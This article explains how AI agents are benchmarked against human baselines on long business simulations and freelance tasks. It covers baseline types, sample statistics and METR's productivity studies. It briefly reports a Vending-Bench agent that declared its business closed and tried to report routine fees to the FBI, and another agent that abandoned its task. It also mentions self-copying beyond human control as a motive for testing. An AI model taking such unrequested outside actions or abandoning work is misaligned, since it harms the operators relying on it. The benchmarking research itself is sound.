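# Benchmarking AI agents against human baselines on long-horizon economic tasks

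## What is compared when an agent is measured against people

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups published benchmarks made of long pieces of economically valuable work, such as running a simulated shop for a year, completing a freelance project or doing a professional's assignment. They compared the AI system's result with a human baseline, a figure for what people achieve. To get this figure, some groups had people do the same work, others bought projects that a freelancer had already completed for a client, and others calculated what a capable person ought to achieve without having anyone try.

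### Agents, scaffolds and runs

The systems being tested are agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop and take many steps without a person directing each one. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. In an agent, the model writes out an action, such as sending an email or changing a price, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeats a common short definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop lets the system try another approach when one fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does not count a system without such a loop as an agent.

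The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), "scaffold" first meant what developers assemble before the model starts work, such as the instructions and the list of tools, while "harness" has come to mean the entire layer around the model. The paper drops the distinction because the two overlap so much in practice. Other papers write "framework", but one term is enough for comparing agents with people.

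The scaffold matters most on long tasks, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and the record of a year of running a shop is several times longer than that limit. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of online shops, deletes the oldest parts of the record whenever it reaches 120,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It also gives the agent a notebook of at most 20 entries that these deletions don't affect. In November, the agent still has what it learned about a supplier in January only if it wrote it in the notebook.

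A score therefore belongs to a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says in its definitions. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), another simulated online shop, tested each of eight models under two scaffolds, a minimal loop and one with built-in planning, memory and code execution. A poor scaffold can make a model look worse beside people than it is. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that some freelance projects call for Photoshop or computer-aided design files, while some of the agents worked on a Linux desktop where the usual commercial programs do not run. The freelancers presumably had the software they needed.

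A run is one complete attempt at a task or simulation, by an agent or a person. The same agent will usually act differently the second time it tries a task, so one good run is weak evidence of reliability, and researchers make several. Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each model five runs in *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

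### Long-horizon and economic tasks

In an example invented for illustration, an agent runs a small simulated stationery shop. It starts with $1,000, pays $5 a day in rent, and has 365 simulated days to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. If it spends most of its cash on diaries in March, it won't have that money when customers want exercise books in August, because the shop's state carries over from day to day. If a new supplier's cheap pens leak, the agent saves money at first but has to give refunds weeks later, by which time it may have ordered twice more.

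A long-horizon task takes a person hours to weeks, or an agent hundreds to thousands of steps, and earlier actions affect later ones. Quantity of work alone does not make a task long. METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

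Designers of business simulations build in these dependencies on purpose. In the shop that Shi and colleagues simulated, each order immediately uses cash to pay the supplier, while returns, fines and bad reviews come later and lower the shop's rating, which reduces future orders. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a set of three simulated businesses, also hides the rules that connect actions to results, so the agent has to learn them by trial. Earlier tests of commercial agents mostly stopped when a conversation or sale ended, but *AutoVend* (2026) objects that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after that. Fan and colleagues compiled the number of steps an agent takes per run in six business simulations. The figures range from about 500 for a simulated startup to between 3,000 and 6,000 for the second version of Vending-Bench.

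A task can be economic because its score is in money, as in the stationery shop, or because it comes from work that people do for pay. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started from the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each, and recruited professionals to turn their own work into tasks. They priced each task by multiplying its estimated hours by the occupation's median hourly wage. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gathered whole projects, mostly from freelancers on the Upwork platform, and recorded the cost and hours that each freelancer reported. A price that a client paid is better evidence of value than the wage calculation, which assumes that the hours were worth buying.

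### Money, deliverables and working time

Fan and colleagues distinguish tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal from tasks that continue indefinitely, an idea borrowed from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. Running a shop is a continuing task, so the natural score is the money accumulated by the time the simulation stops.

The final score can be defined in more than one way. In the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson counted cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. According to the research group Epoch AI, the second version counts only the money balance at the end of the year. If the stationery shop closes with $3,500 in cash and notebooks worth $1,500 at wholesale, it scores $5,000 under the older rule and $3,500 under the newer one. An agent that keeps buying stock until the last day scores much lower under the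 newer rule.

Freelance projects and professional assignments end with a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a set of drawings. Judges compare the agent's deliverable with a reference deliverable, the finished work of a paid professional. For their freelance benchmark, Mazeika and colleagues report an automation rate, the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues report a win-or-tie rate, which is how often expert judges prefer the agent's work or rate the two equal. The two measures are similar, but the judges receive different instructions. In the freelance benchmark they decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work as commissioned, while in GDPval they rank unlabelled pieces of work against each other.

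The remaining kind of score is success or failure on a task of known human duration. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, then recorded how often each agent succeeded on the same tasks. Agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. A curve fitted to these results gives each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The time horizon doesn't measure the agent's own speed, so an agent with a two-hour time horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes or work on it all day. Human times serve here to measure task difficulty, whereas in the simulated shop and the freelance project the agent's performance is compared directly with people's.

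### Where the comparison figure comes from

Benchmarks use six kinds of comparison figure. Three come from people doing the work: a person's own run, a professional's deliverable and a recorded working time. The other three are an estimate of what a good human would achieve, the score of a fixed rule and an upper bound. The stationery shop example shows how a researcher would obtain each.

A measured baseline is a human baseline that comes from having people do the task. The researcher gives a person the same controls, instructions and $1,000 as the agent, and lets them play through the year. If the person finishes with $6,000, that is the baseline. The result depends heavily on who takes part. Backlund and Petersson used one person with no prior knowledge of the task, and Shi and colleagues used three with no experience of running an online shop, so both baselines describe newcomers. Someone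 who had run a stationery shop for ten years might earn much more.

Comparing an agent with a professional's deliverable requires a smaller piece of the business. Suppose a real shop once paid a designer $300 for a back-to-school catalogue. The researcher buys the catalogue, the brief, the photographs and the price list, gives the agent everything except the catalogue, and asks judges to compare the agent's version with the designer's. The designer may never have known the work would be used in a test, which is an advantage because the judges see what a client got for the money.

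To measure a working time, the researcher picks a job with a checkable answer, such as finding the errors in the shop's June accounts, and times several bookkeepers. Three succeed, in 1.5, 2 and 3 hours, and a fourth gives up. METR keeps only the successful times and takes their geometric mean, here the cube root of their product, which is about 2.1 hours. The agent then gets the same accounts and either finds the errors or fails. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates instead, so a working time can be partly a guess.

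An estimated baseline is a guess that the benchmark's designers make by calculation or judgment, without anyone doing the task. For example, they might reason that a sensible shopkeeper would break even for 30 days while looking for a good supplier and then clear $30 a day for the other 335, ending with about $11,000. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, made an estimate of a strong human strategy for the second version of its simulation. Such estimates can be reasonable, but the designers know every supplier's price and how customers respond to every change. A shopkeeper without that knowledge might never find the strategy they have in mind.

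A rule-based baseline is the score of a simple program that follows preset rules and uses no language model. For the stationery shop, the program could reorder any item with fewer than ten left each morning and charge twice the wholesale price, which might make $4,000. The program that Shi and colleagues wrote is only slightly more complex. Each day it drops inactive products and those with supplier trouble, and replaces them with products from the daily market report. A rule-based baseline does not measure human performance, but it should be reported alongside the human baseline because an agent that cannot beat it has gained nothing from its judgement.

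An upper bound is the designers' estimate of the highest score the task allows. In a simulated shop, they can use the hidden demand figures to compute the best price for every item on every day, assume that the shelves never run empty, and arrive at, say, $20,000. No shopkeeper could expect to reach this score, because players can't see those figures. Some papers report a weaker figure that is easy to mistake for an upper bound. *RetailBench* (2026), a simulated supermarket, includes an "oracle", a program that reads the suppliers' hidden quality scores but otherwise follows fixed rules. According to the paper, this policy is not optimal, so an agent could in principle beat it.

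If the agent ends the year with $5,000, it has earned 83% of the novice's total, 45% of the shopkeeper's estimated total, 25% more than the fixed rule and 25% of the upper bound. It would be defensible to report that the agent reached either 83% or 45% of human performance, but only the 83% figure is based on what a person earned.

### Why researchers want the comparison

The simplest reason to include a human baseline is that a dollar score alone doesn't show how well an agent did. A shop's profit has no fixed maximum, unlike an exam mark, so $5,000 could be an excellent result or a poor one. Backlund and Petersson gave this as their reason for having a person play the vending simulation.

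Another reason is to forecast automation. Kwa and colleagues argue that individual benchmarks saturate too quickly and differ too much from each other to show progress over many years. Human working time puts very weak and very strong models on one scale, and researchers can extend the trend to estimate when agents will manage tasks that take a person a month. Patwardhan and colleagues add that statistics on AI adoption and economic growth arrive late, because technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. A direct test can measure ability earlier. The forecast needs care even when the test is sound. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such benchmarks to mean that professionals delegate more and spend more time checking results, because the test tasks are tidy and self-contained, unlike whole jobs.

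The last reason is risk. Many AI developers have committed to basing their safety measures on tests for specific capabilities. Kwa and colleagues argue that these tests should track the ability to work autonomously for long periods, since an agent would need it to develop weapons or to copy itself beyond human control. Backlund and Petersson also built their vending business partly because many hypothetical dangerous scenarios require an AI to acquire capital. Anthropic, which later put one of its models in charge of a small shop in its office, likewise regards such a business as a preliminary test of whether an AI can manage and acquire economic resources.

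## How human performance on long tasks is measured

In the stationery shop example, a newcomer finished the year with $6,000, so the agent's $5,000 was 83% of the human baseline. Another researcher could get a baseline of $3,000 or $12,000 from the same simulation by recruiting different people, paying them differently or letting them practise. Conditions that hold people back make the agent look better, because they lower the human score when the measure is money or quality. If the measure is working time, these conditions make people take longer, and an agent that completes the job gets credit for a longer task.

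### Choosing people and conditions

The human baseline can change several times over depending on who is recruited. On a small set of fixes to METR's code, Kwa and colleagues found that hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintain that code. Both groups were professionals, so a comparison with "a professional" can mean very different things. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers to decide whether they want novices, experts or a mixture, and to keep members of their own team out of the sample. In a simulated shop, for example, the team knows the hidden rules and would score far above a newcomer.

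Many researchers recruit people they can easily reach. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, used completion times from people in the researchers' professional networks, and METR found most of its participants the same way. It is unclear which way this biases the results, because these people are probably more skilled than the average engineer but often work outside their speciality, which slows them down. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of interactive puzzles, instead tested 486 members of the general public without selecting for any skill. That suits puzzles that need no training, but it would give a very low baseline for drafting a contract.

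Hourly pay gives people little reason to hurry or do well, so it tends to produce lower scores and longer times than paying for results. METR paid an hourly rate plus a bonus for success and a larger bonus for being the fastest person on the task. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this still rewarded slowness. Suppose someone earning $75 an hour has a one-in-three chance of being fastest on a task that takes people two hours on average. The $150 speed bonus is worth $50 in expectation, while working an extra hour pays $75. The argument is weaker if the person could spend the saved hour on another paid task, and Witkin offers no direct evidence that anyone deliberately worked slowly. In a simulated shop, the obvious reward is a share of the profit. A single prize for the best result would encourage people who were far behind late in the simulation to gamble their remaining cash.

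The time limit can determine whether agents or humans score higher. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when the limit was 32 hours.

METR generally gives human participants the same instructions and tools as the agent, which keeps the conditions equal. But a person who has to run a shop by typing commands and reading raw text will probably earn less than one with a spreadsheet and a sales chart. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on a distinction between performance, the score someone gets under particular conditions, and competence, the underlying ability. An awkward interface can lower performance without changing competence. In an image-sorting experiment, Cowley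 and colleagues showed people blurred reminders of pictures they had already seen, because the experiment was not meant to test memory. A researcher could similarly give the human shopkeeper a running list of past orders.

Practice improves human results, and people cannot unlearn it. An agent remembers nothing from earlier runs unless its scaffold saves notes, but a person who repeats a shop-running task remembers which supplier sold leaking pens. Cowley and colleagues therefore accepted only people who had never done one of their laboratory's tasks. Excluding practice has a drawback, because experienced workers already know their jobs. METR believes its recorded times probably overstate how long an expert would need, since participants know much less about a task's background than professionals know about their daily work.

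### What a small sample can establish

Suppose that three people run the stationery shop and finish with $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000. The mean is $6,000 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is $2,000. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean is

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of people and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. The multiplier is large for small samples because a few scores give only a rough idea of the spread. For three people it is 4.30, compared with 1.96 for a very large sample. The calculation is 6,000 ± 4.30 × 2,000 / 1.73, so the interval runs from about $1,030 to $10,970. This assumes that the three are a random sample and that scores in the wider population roughly follow a bell curve.

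If the agent's average of $5,000 were exact, dividing it by each end of the interval would put the agent somewhere between 46% and 485% of human performance. But the agent's average comes from a few runs, so it is uncertain too. Say that five runs give it a standard error of $500. The human mean has a standard error of $1,155, which is the standard deviation divided by √3. Fieller's method for ratios then finds the values of R, the agent-to-human ratio, that satisfy

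(5,000 − 6,000R)² = 4.30² × (500² + 1,155²R²)

The solutions are about 0.36 and 4.9, so the interval on the ratio is roughly 36% to 490%. Nearly all of its width comes from uncertainty in the human estimate.

More people would help a great deal. The table keeps the same mean and standard deviation, and treats the agent's average as exact.

| People tested | t | 95% interval for the human mean | Agent's $5,000 as a share of the human mean |
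|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | $1,030 to $10,970 | 46% to 485% |
| 5 | 2.78 | $3,520 to $8,480 | 59% to 142% |
| 10 | 2.26 | $4,570 to $7,430 | 67% to 109% |
| 20 | 2.09 | $5,060 to $6,940 | 72% to 99% |

With ten people, the researcher still couldn't tell whether the agent did better or worse than the human average. With 20, there would be just enough evidence to say it did worse. Shi and colleagues tested three people in their simulated online shop. Backlund and Petersson tested one person in Vending-Bench, which is too few to calculate a standard deviation or a confidence interval.

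These intervals cover only chance variation in who was sampled. If all 20 people were friends of the researcher, the interval would be narrow and might still miss the average for shopkeepers in general. Witkin similarly criticizes the published intervals for METR's time horizons because they come from resampling the tasks and the agents' runs with the human times held fixed, which leaves out any uncertainty about the people. Witkin also says nobody could calculate a proper interval for the human times, partly because the same people attempted several tasks. That goes too far, since a researcher can allow for repeated participants by resampling people instead of attempts. Bias from recruiting through personal networks is harder to remove.

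### Failed and abandoned attempts

Suppose the three shopkeepers came from a group of five, in which the fourth went bankrupt and ended with nothing and the fifth stopped playing on day 90 with $1,000 in cash. If the researcher excludes both, the human mean is $6,000 and the agent reaches 83% of it. Including the bankrupt shopkeeper lowers the mean to $4,500 and raises the agent's share to 111%. Also counting the fifth at $1,000 lowers the mean to $3,800 and raises the agent's share to 132%. The researcher's choice of whom to count therefore determines whether the agent scores above or below the human mean.

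The bankruptcy should count, because researchers count an agent's bankrupt runs. The abandoned attempt is harder to score, because the person may have been bored rather than incapable. One solution is to report both extremes. The agent's share is 139% if the person who quit would have ended with nothing, and 96% if they would have matched the best score of $8,000.

People often fail at long tasks. In the data that Kwa and colleagues used, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks lasting seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at longer ones. *Think Fast* reports 495 successes in 733 attempts. Both studies used only successful attempts to set a task's duration. This gives more weight to people who found the task easiest, so the task looks shorter than it would be for a typical person, and an agent that completes it gets less credit. Adding failed attempts to the average can make tasks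 look even shorter. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1.

Another approach is to count people's failed attempts as part of the result. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human data to find the longest tasks on which an agent is still more reliable than the people were. By this measure, agents' time horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. If many people gave up because the pay was poor or the task was dull, the human success rate understates what they could do, and this measure makes agents seem to overtake people too early.

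### What researchers should disclose

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers report them. Cowley and colleagues examined claims that language models had surpassed people at language tasks, and found that the studies behind the human scores often omitted the number of participants, how they were recruited or how much their scores varied. One much-cited claim that a program had beaten people at classifying images was based on one person's performance.

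*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for AI developers who publish results from chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and expect much of the checklist to apply in other fields. For human baselines, it sets a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
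| Results | Summary statistics, such as the mean | Measures of uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated people, how long people actually spent, and any problems during the test |
| No human baseline | The reason for leaving it out | Supporting detail, such as the estimated cost |
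| Substitute for a human baseline | Another point of comparison | Why it is a valid comparison, and its main uncertainties |

For long economic tasks, researchers should also report how many people started and how many finished, how much practice they had, and when the test took place, since none of these has its own entry. Whether participants could use AI belongs under resources, but it is now important enough to report separately.

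Reporting is often incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole checklist. Many details appeared in only some of the reports, and a few appeared in none. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, found only a few benchmarks that directly report how long people take.

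### The cost of long baselines, and the shortcuts

Cowley and colleagues could afford 134 participants and 50 answers to each question because the questions were short and the pay was about $15 an hour. Long professional tasks are far more expensive. At $100 an hour, each attempt at an eight-hour task costs $800. An attempt at a month-long task, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, costs $16,700, so having ten people each attempt 20 such tasks would cost about $3.3 million. All the human attempts that Kwa and colleagues used came to 2,529 hours, enough for about 15 attempts at a month-long task. Simulated businesses are also expensive to test with people. One simulated year in the second version of Vending-Bench takes an agent 3,000 to 6,000 steps, which would take a person 50 to 100 hours at a minute per step.

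Unlike agents, people get tired over many hours of work. Some professionals will also leave partway through to return to their jobs, and those who stay may be unusually patient or unusually short of money. Yet benchmark designers need longer tasks. According to the *Progress Report* (2026), METR's original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and by early 2026 agents had nearly saturated even an expanded set.

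Shortening the episode is the simplest way to save money. A researcher could have people run the stationery shop for 30 days and compare their profit with the agent's after the same 30 days. But this removes many of the delayed consequences that make the task long. Diaries bought in March could not cause a cash shortage in August, and some refunds for leaking pens would arrive after the game had ended. Fixed overhead also takes up a larger share of a short task. Witkin notes that METR staff watched recordings of people at work and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

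Another option is to ask experts how long a task would take. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, checked such estimates on 96 tasks by having experts who were new to each task do it from scratch. The estimates averaged 1.70 hours and the actual times 1.37 hours, a 24% overestimate. (The paper reports 33%, apparently because it used the 1.82-hour average for the whole benchmark.) This error is small compared with the gap between contractors and maintainers, but the tasks took under two hours, and estimates for week-long projects may be much worse. Having people do the work also exposed minor faults in 10% of the tasks, which estimates alone might have missed.

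Estimates of how long people take on tasks are now common. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% between March and October on research tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model's estimates of how long people would take. The resulting trend may still be informative, but a systematic error in the estimates would shift every agent's time horizon.

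Researchers can also collect work that someone has already paid for, as Mazeika and colleagues did with freelance projects. SWE-Lancer, which Kwa and colleagues describe, contains 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork with total payouts of more than $1 million. Existing work costs less to obtain than a new attempt, and its price is what a client actually paid. But a collection of finished, paid jobs leaves out freelancers who missed the deadline or gave up, so the human success rate is 100% by construction, while all of the agent's failures are counted.

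### When people will not work without AI

A human baseline recorded once stays the same while both agents and workers change. McCaslin and colleagues regard this stability as an advantage, because human performance is a steadier reference point than the score of the latest AI system. A fixed baseline lets researchers compare an agent from 2024 with one from 2026, but it is a problem for a shop owner deciding whether to use an agent or an employee, because the employee now has AI tools too. If a bookkeeper needed two hours to check the June accounts in 2023 and needs 40 minutes today with an AI assistant, an agent that takes an hour is faster than the old baseline but slower than the bookkeeper is now.

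Human baselines differ in whether people can use AI. The figures in *WeirdML Time Horizons* assume a researcher without any AI help, while the people tested on RE-Bench could use language models, according to the paper. People finish sooner with AI help, so using their times makes an agent's time horizon look shorter.

Collecting new baselines from people working without AI has become difficult. METR encountered the problem while studying how much AI tools speed up programmers. In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced developers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks done without AI served as the human baseline. Those done with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

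Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* what went wrong with the follow-up, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect, and METR does not trust either estimate.

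The main reason is that developers increasingly refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Others took part but withheld some tasks. In surveys by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of developers said they had done this because they didn't want to do those tasks without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such a job removes a possible saving of 18 hours from the data. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common, though METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more. Timing also became unreliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

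METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds these developers up, and that the estimates are very weak evidence of the effect's true size. A benchmark that asked people to run a simulated shop or draft a contract without AI would have the same problem, because those who agreed would tend to be people who get little from AI, and researchers would not know whether they were better or worse than others at working without it.

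METR listed several alternatives. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop people withholding particular tasks, but more developers would refuse to take part, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect. Surveys avoid refusals, but people judge their own speed badly. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.

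METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants did not have to give up AI and could not choose an easier task. But the baseline was a person with an older model, so the result does not show how either group would compare with people working alone.

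## Simulated businesses run by people and by agents

In at least six studies from 2025 and 2026, people and agents ran the same simulated business. People finished far ahead of the best agent in two studies and did much worse than the agents in another. Results in the other three were close or hard to interpret. Four of the six studies tested six people or fewer, so the results depend heavily on who played, how long they had and what they could see.

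### One person and a vending machine

The original Vending-Bench, from February 2025, is the earliest of the six. Backlund and Petersson gave each player $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots. The simulation charges $2 a day, and a player who can't pay it ten days in a row goes bankrupt. To get stock, the player searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. GPT-4o writes the replies, using real information about each wholesaler. Goods arrive in a storeroom a few days after the order. A separate agent follows the player's instructions to stock the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. Every morning the player learns what sold the day before.

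A formula determines sales. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a normal price, the number sold per day at that price, and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to a price change. Suppose a drink sells six cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. A price of $2.50 is 25% above normal, so in the simplest version of the formula sales fall by 37.5%, to 3.75 cans. If each can costs $1 wholesale, the higher price earns about $5.60 a day instead of $6. The simulation also adjusts for the weekday, month and weather, increases sales for a good variety of products, and adds random noise. Players never see these numbers and must infer them from daily sales.

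In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, the score is net worth, including unsold stock and money still inside the machine. One person played for five hours through a chat window and ended with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of nine models, averaged $2,218 over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and the other seven models averaged less than the person's score.

But the simulated periods differed in length. Backlund and Petersson stopped each agent after 2,000 messages, while the person got through 67 days in five hours. They don't list the length of Sonnet's runs, but Sonnet stopped making sales after 102 days on average, which was 82.2% of the run. This implies that a run lasted about 102 / 0.822 = 124 days. The same calculation gives about 107 days for o3-mini.

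| Player | Final net worth | Gain over $500 | Simulated days | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mean of five runs | $2,218 | $1,718 | about 124 | about $13.80 |
| One person | $844 | $344 | 67 | $5.14 |
| o3-mini, mean of five runs | $907 | $407 | about 107 | about $3.80 |

Sonnet gained five times as much as the person in total but only 2.7 times as much per day. o3-mini gained more than the person in total but less per day. The daily figures probably still understate the person's ability. A business grows faster once it has suppliers and cash, so the person's daily gain would probably have risen by day 124.

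Unsold stock also made up much of Sonnet's net worth. The person ended with about as much cash as Sonnet, and only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than the original $500 in cash. Sonnet's lead would have mostly disappeared under the Vending-Bench 2 rule, which counts only money.

Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, the starting money less twelve daily fees. It seems to be the run in which the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date, but the goods arrived later that day. The second agent found nothing to stock, and instead of waiting, the first agent declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. Most of the other failures started with the same mistake about deliveries. In one of them, o3-mini wrote out its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300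 messages, so none of them ran.

Backlund and Petersson expect people's results to vary much less than this, partly because their player thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they played, though that is one person's opinion of their own ability. The player negotiated with suppliers and tried a wide range of products, but didn't find, as Sonnet did in its best run, that sales rose on certain days of the week.

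### Forty-five minutes on a content platform

*EcoGym*, from a research team at the Chinese phone maker OPPO, has three simulations, but people played only Operation. In it, the player runs a content platform and is scored on the average number of daily users. People did not play the vending and freelancing simulations because those take 1,500 to 2,000 steps, and the researchers found it hard to keep anyone's attention for that long.

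Each simulated day, the player takes one of four actions: advertise for users, make the feed more stimulating, pay creators, or tighten moderation. A more stimulating feed keeps users but lowers the quality of the content, and stricter moderation raises quality but discourages creators. If the player does nothing, creators gradually leave and the audience shrinks towards zero. An episode took people about 45 minutes, or about seven seconds per decision if they played all 365 days.

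People averaged 1,404 daily users. In the text, the OPPO team reports that four models beat this figure and describes the result as "super-human performance". In the main results table, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, with 1,572. Of the other three models named in the text, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1,281, Gemini 3 Flash 1,258 and DeepSeek V3.2 1,090, the second-lowest of eleven models. Grok 4.1 Fast and GLM-4.7, which the text doesn't name, both scored higher than these three.

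A side experiment may explain part of the discrepancy. When the researchers let the two Gemini models write out their reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 1,197 to 1,398, still just below people, and Gemini 3 Pro reached its best score, which could have been above 1,404. But the experiment covered only the Gemini models, so it can't explain the discrepancy for DeepSeek. The appendix doesn't resolve the question either, since it shows the interface that people used but doesn't give individual scores or the number of participants.

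Even the one clear win, Claude's 12% lead in Operation, is weak evidence. The researchers ran each model there once and compared it with an unknown number of people, whom they call experts without describing their experience.

### A year of online orders

MerchantBench, published by Shi and colleagues in July 2026, simulates a shop order by order, using the prices and daily demand of 98,843 real products from 1688, Alibaba's Chinese wholesale site. The player starts with RMB 2,000 in cash and a RMB 1,000 deposit, and can list up to 50 products at a time. The shop holds no stock. It buys each item from the supplier as soon as a customer orders it, and receives the customer's money up to a week after delivery.

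Suppose an item costs RMB 50 and sells for RMB 80. A normal order earns RMB 30, but the shop spends the RMB 50 before it receives payment, so a sudden rise in sales can use up its cash. If the customer gets a refund and keeps the item, the shop loses the whole RMB 50 and needs the profit from nearly two normal orders to recover it. If the customer sends the item back, the shop recovers the RMB 50 but pays an RMB 8 fine. Bad outcomes also lower the shop's rating, and the worst rating cuts demand to a tenth of normal. If fines use up the deposit, the shop closes permanently.

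In this simulation, a new listing gets a fifth of normal traffic at first, reaches full traffic after two weeks, and loses more than half of it over the next 100 days. Demand also varies by season. A player who finds good products in June and doesn't replace them will therefore earn less and less.

The three novices each played one full simulated year on a dashboard over five calendar days. Shi and colleagues ran their eight models three times under each scaffold, for 16 configurations and 48 runs. In the table below, the Hermes scaffold adds planning, memory and code execution to the minimal loop.

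| Player | Final net assets (RMB) | Orders | Profit margin | Sustained activity | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, mean of three | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 100% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 22.2% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 66.1% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with minimal loop | 40,890 | 996 | 51.3% | 99.4% | 7,257 |
| Rule-based program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 100% | 3,236 |

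Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, the best of the 16 configurations, reached 27% of the human mean. People accepted a lower profit margin but handled almost five times as many orders. The rule-based program beat six of the 16 configurations.

Players could act every 12 simulated hours, or 730 times in the year. Shi and colleagues measured sustained activity as the share of these opportunities in which a player took any action during their least active 30-day stretch. The share ranged from 11% to 99% for agents and was 100% for every person.

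Constant activity wasn't enough to match people's earnings. The rule-based program never missed an opportunity but earned about a ninth as much as people. GPT-5.6 Sol with the minimal loop made nearly as many tool calls as people but earned less than a fifth as much.

The records of individual runs show several ways in which agents went wrong:

- **Doing less over time.** Qwen3.7-Max with the minimal loop acted in 68% of its opportunities in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. More and more of what it still did was checking on suppliers instead of looking for new products.
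- **Giving up.** On day 104 of one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded that its shop couldn't recover. It then did nothing in 355 of the 523 opportunities that remained.
- **Acting on a false rule.** Claude Opus 4.8 inferred that removing weak products would send their customers to the others. In the simulation each listing has its own demand, so this only lost sales. The shop went from 47 listings on day 54 to three on day 322.
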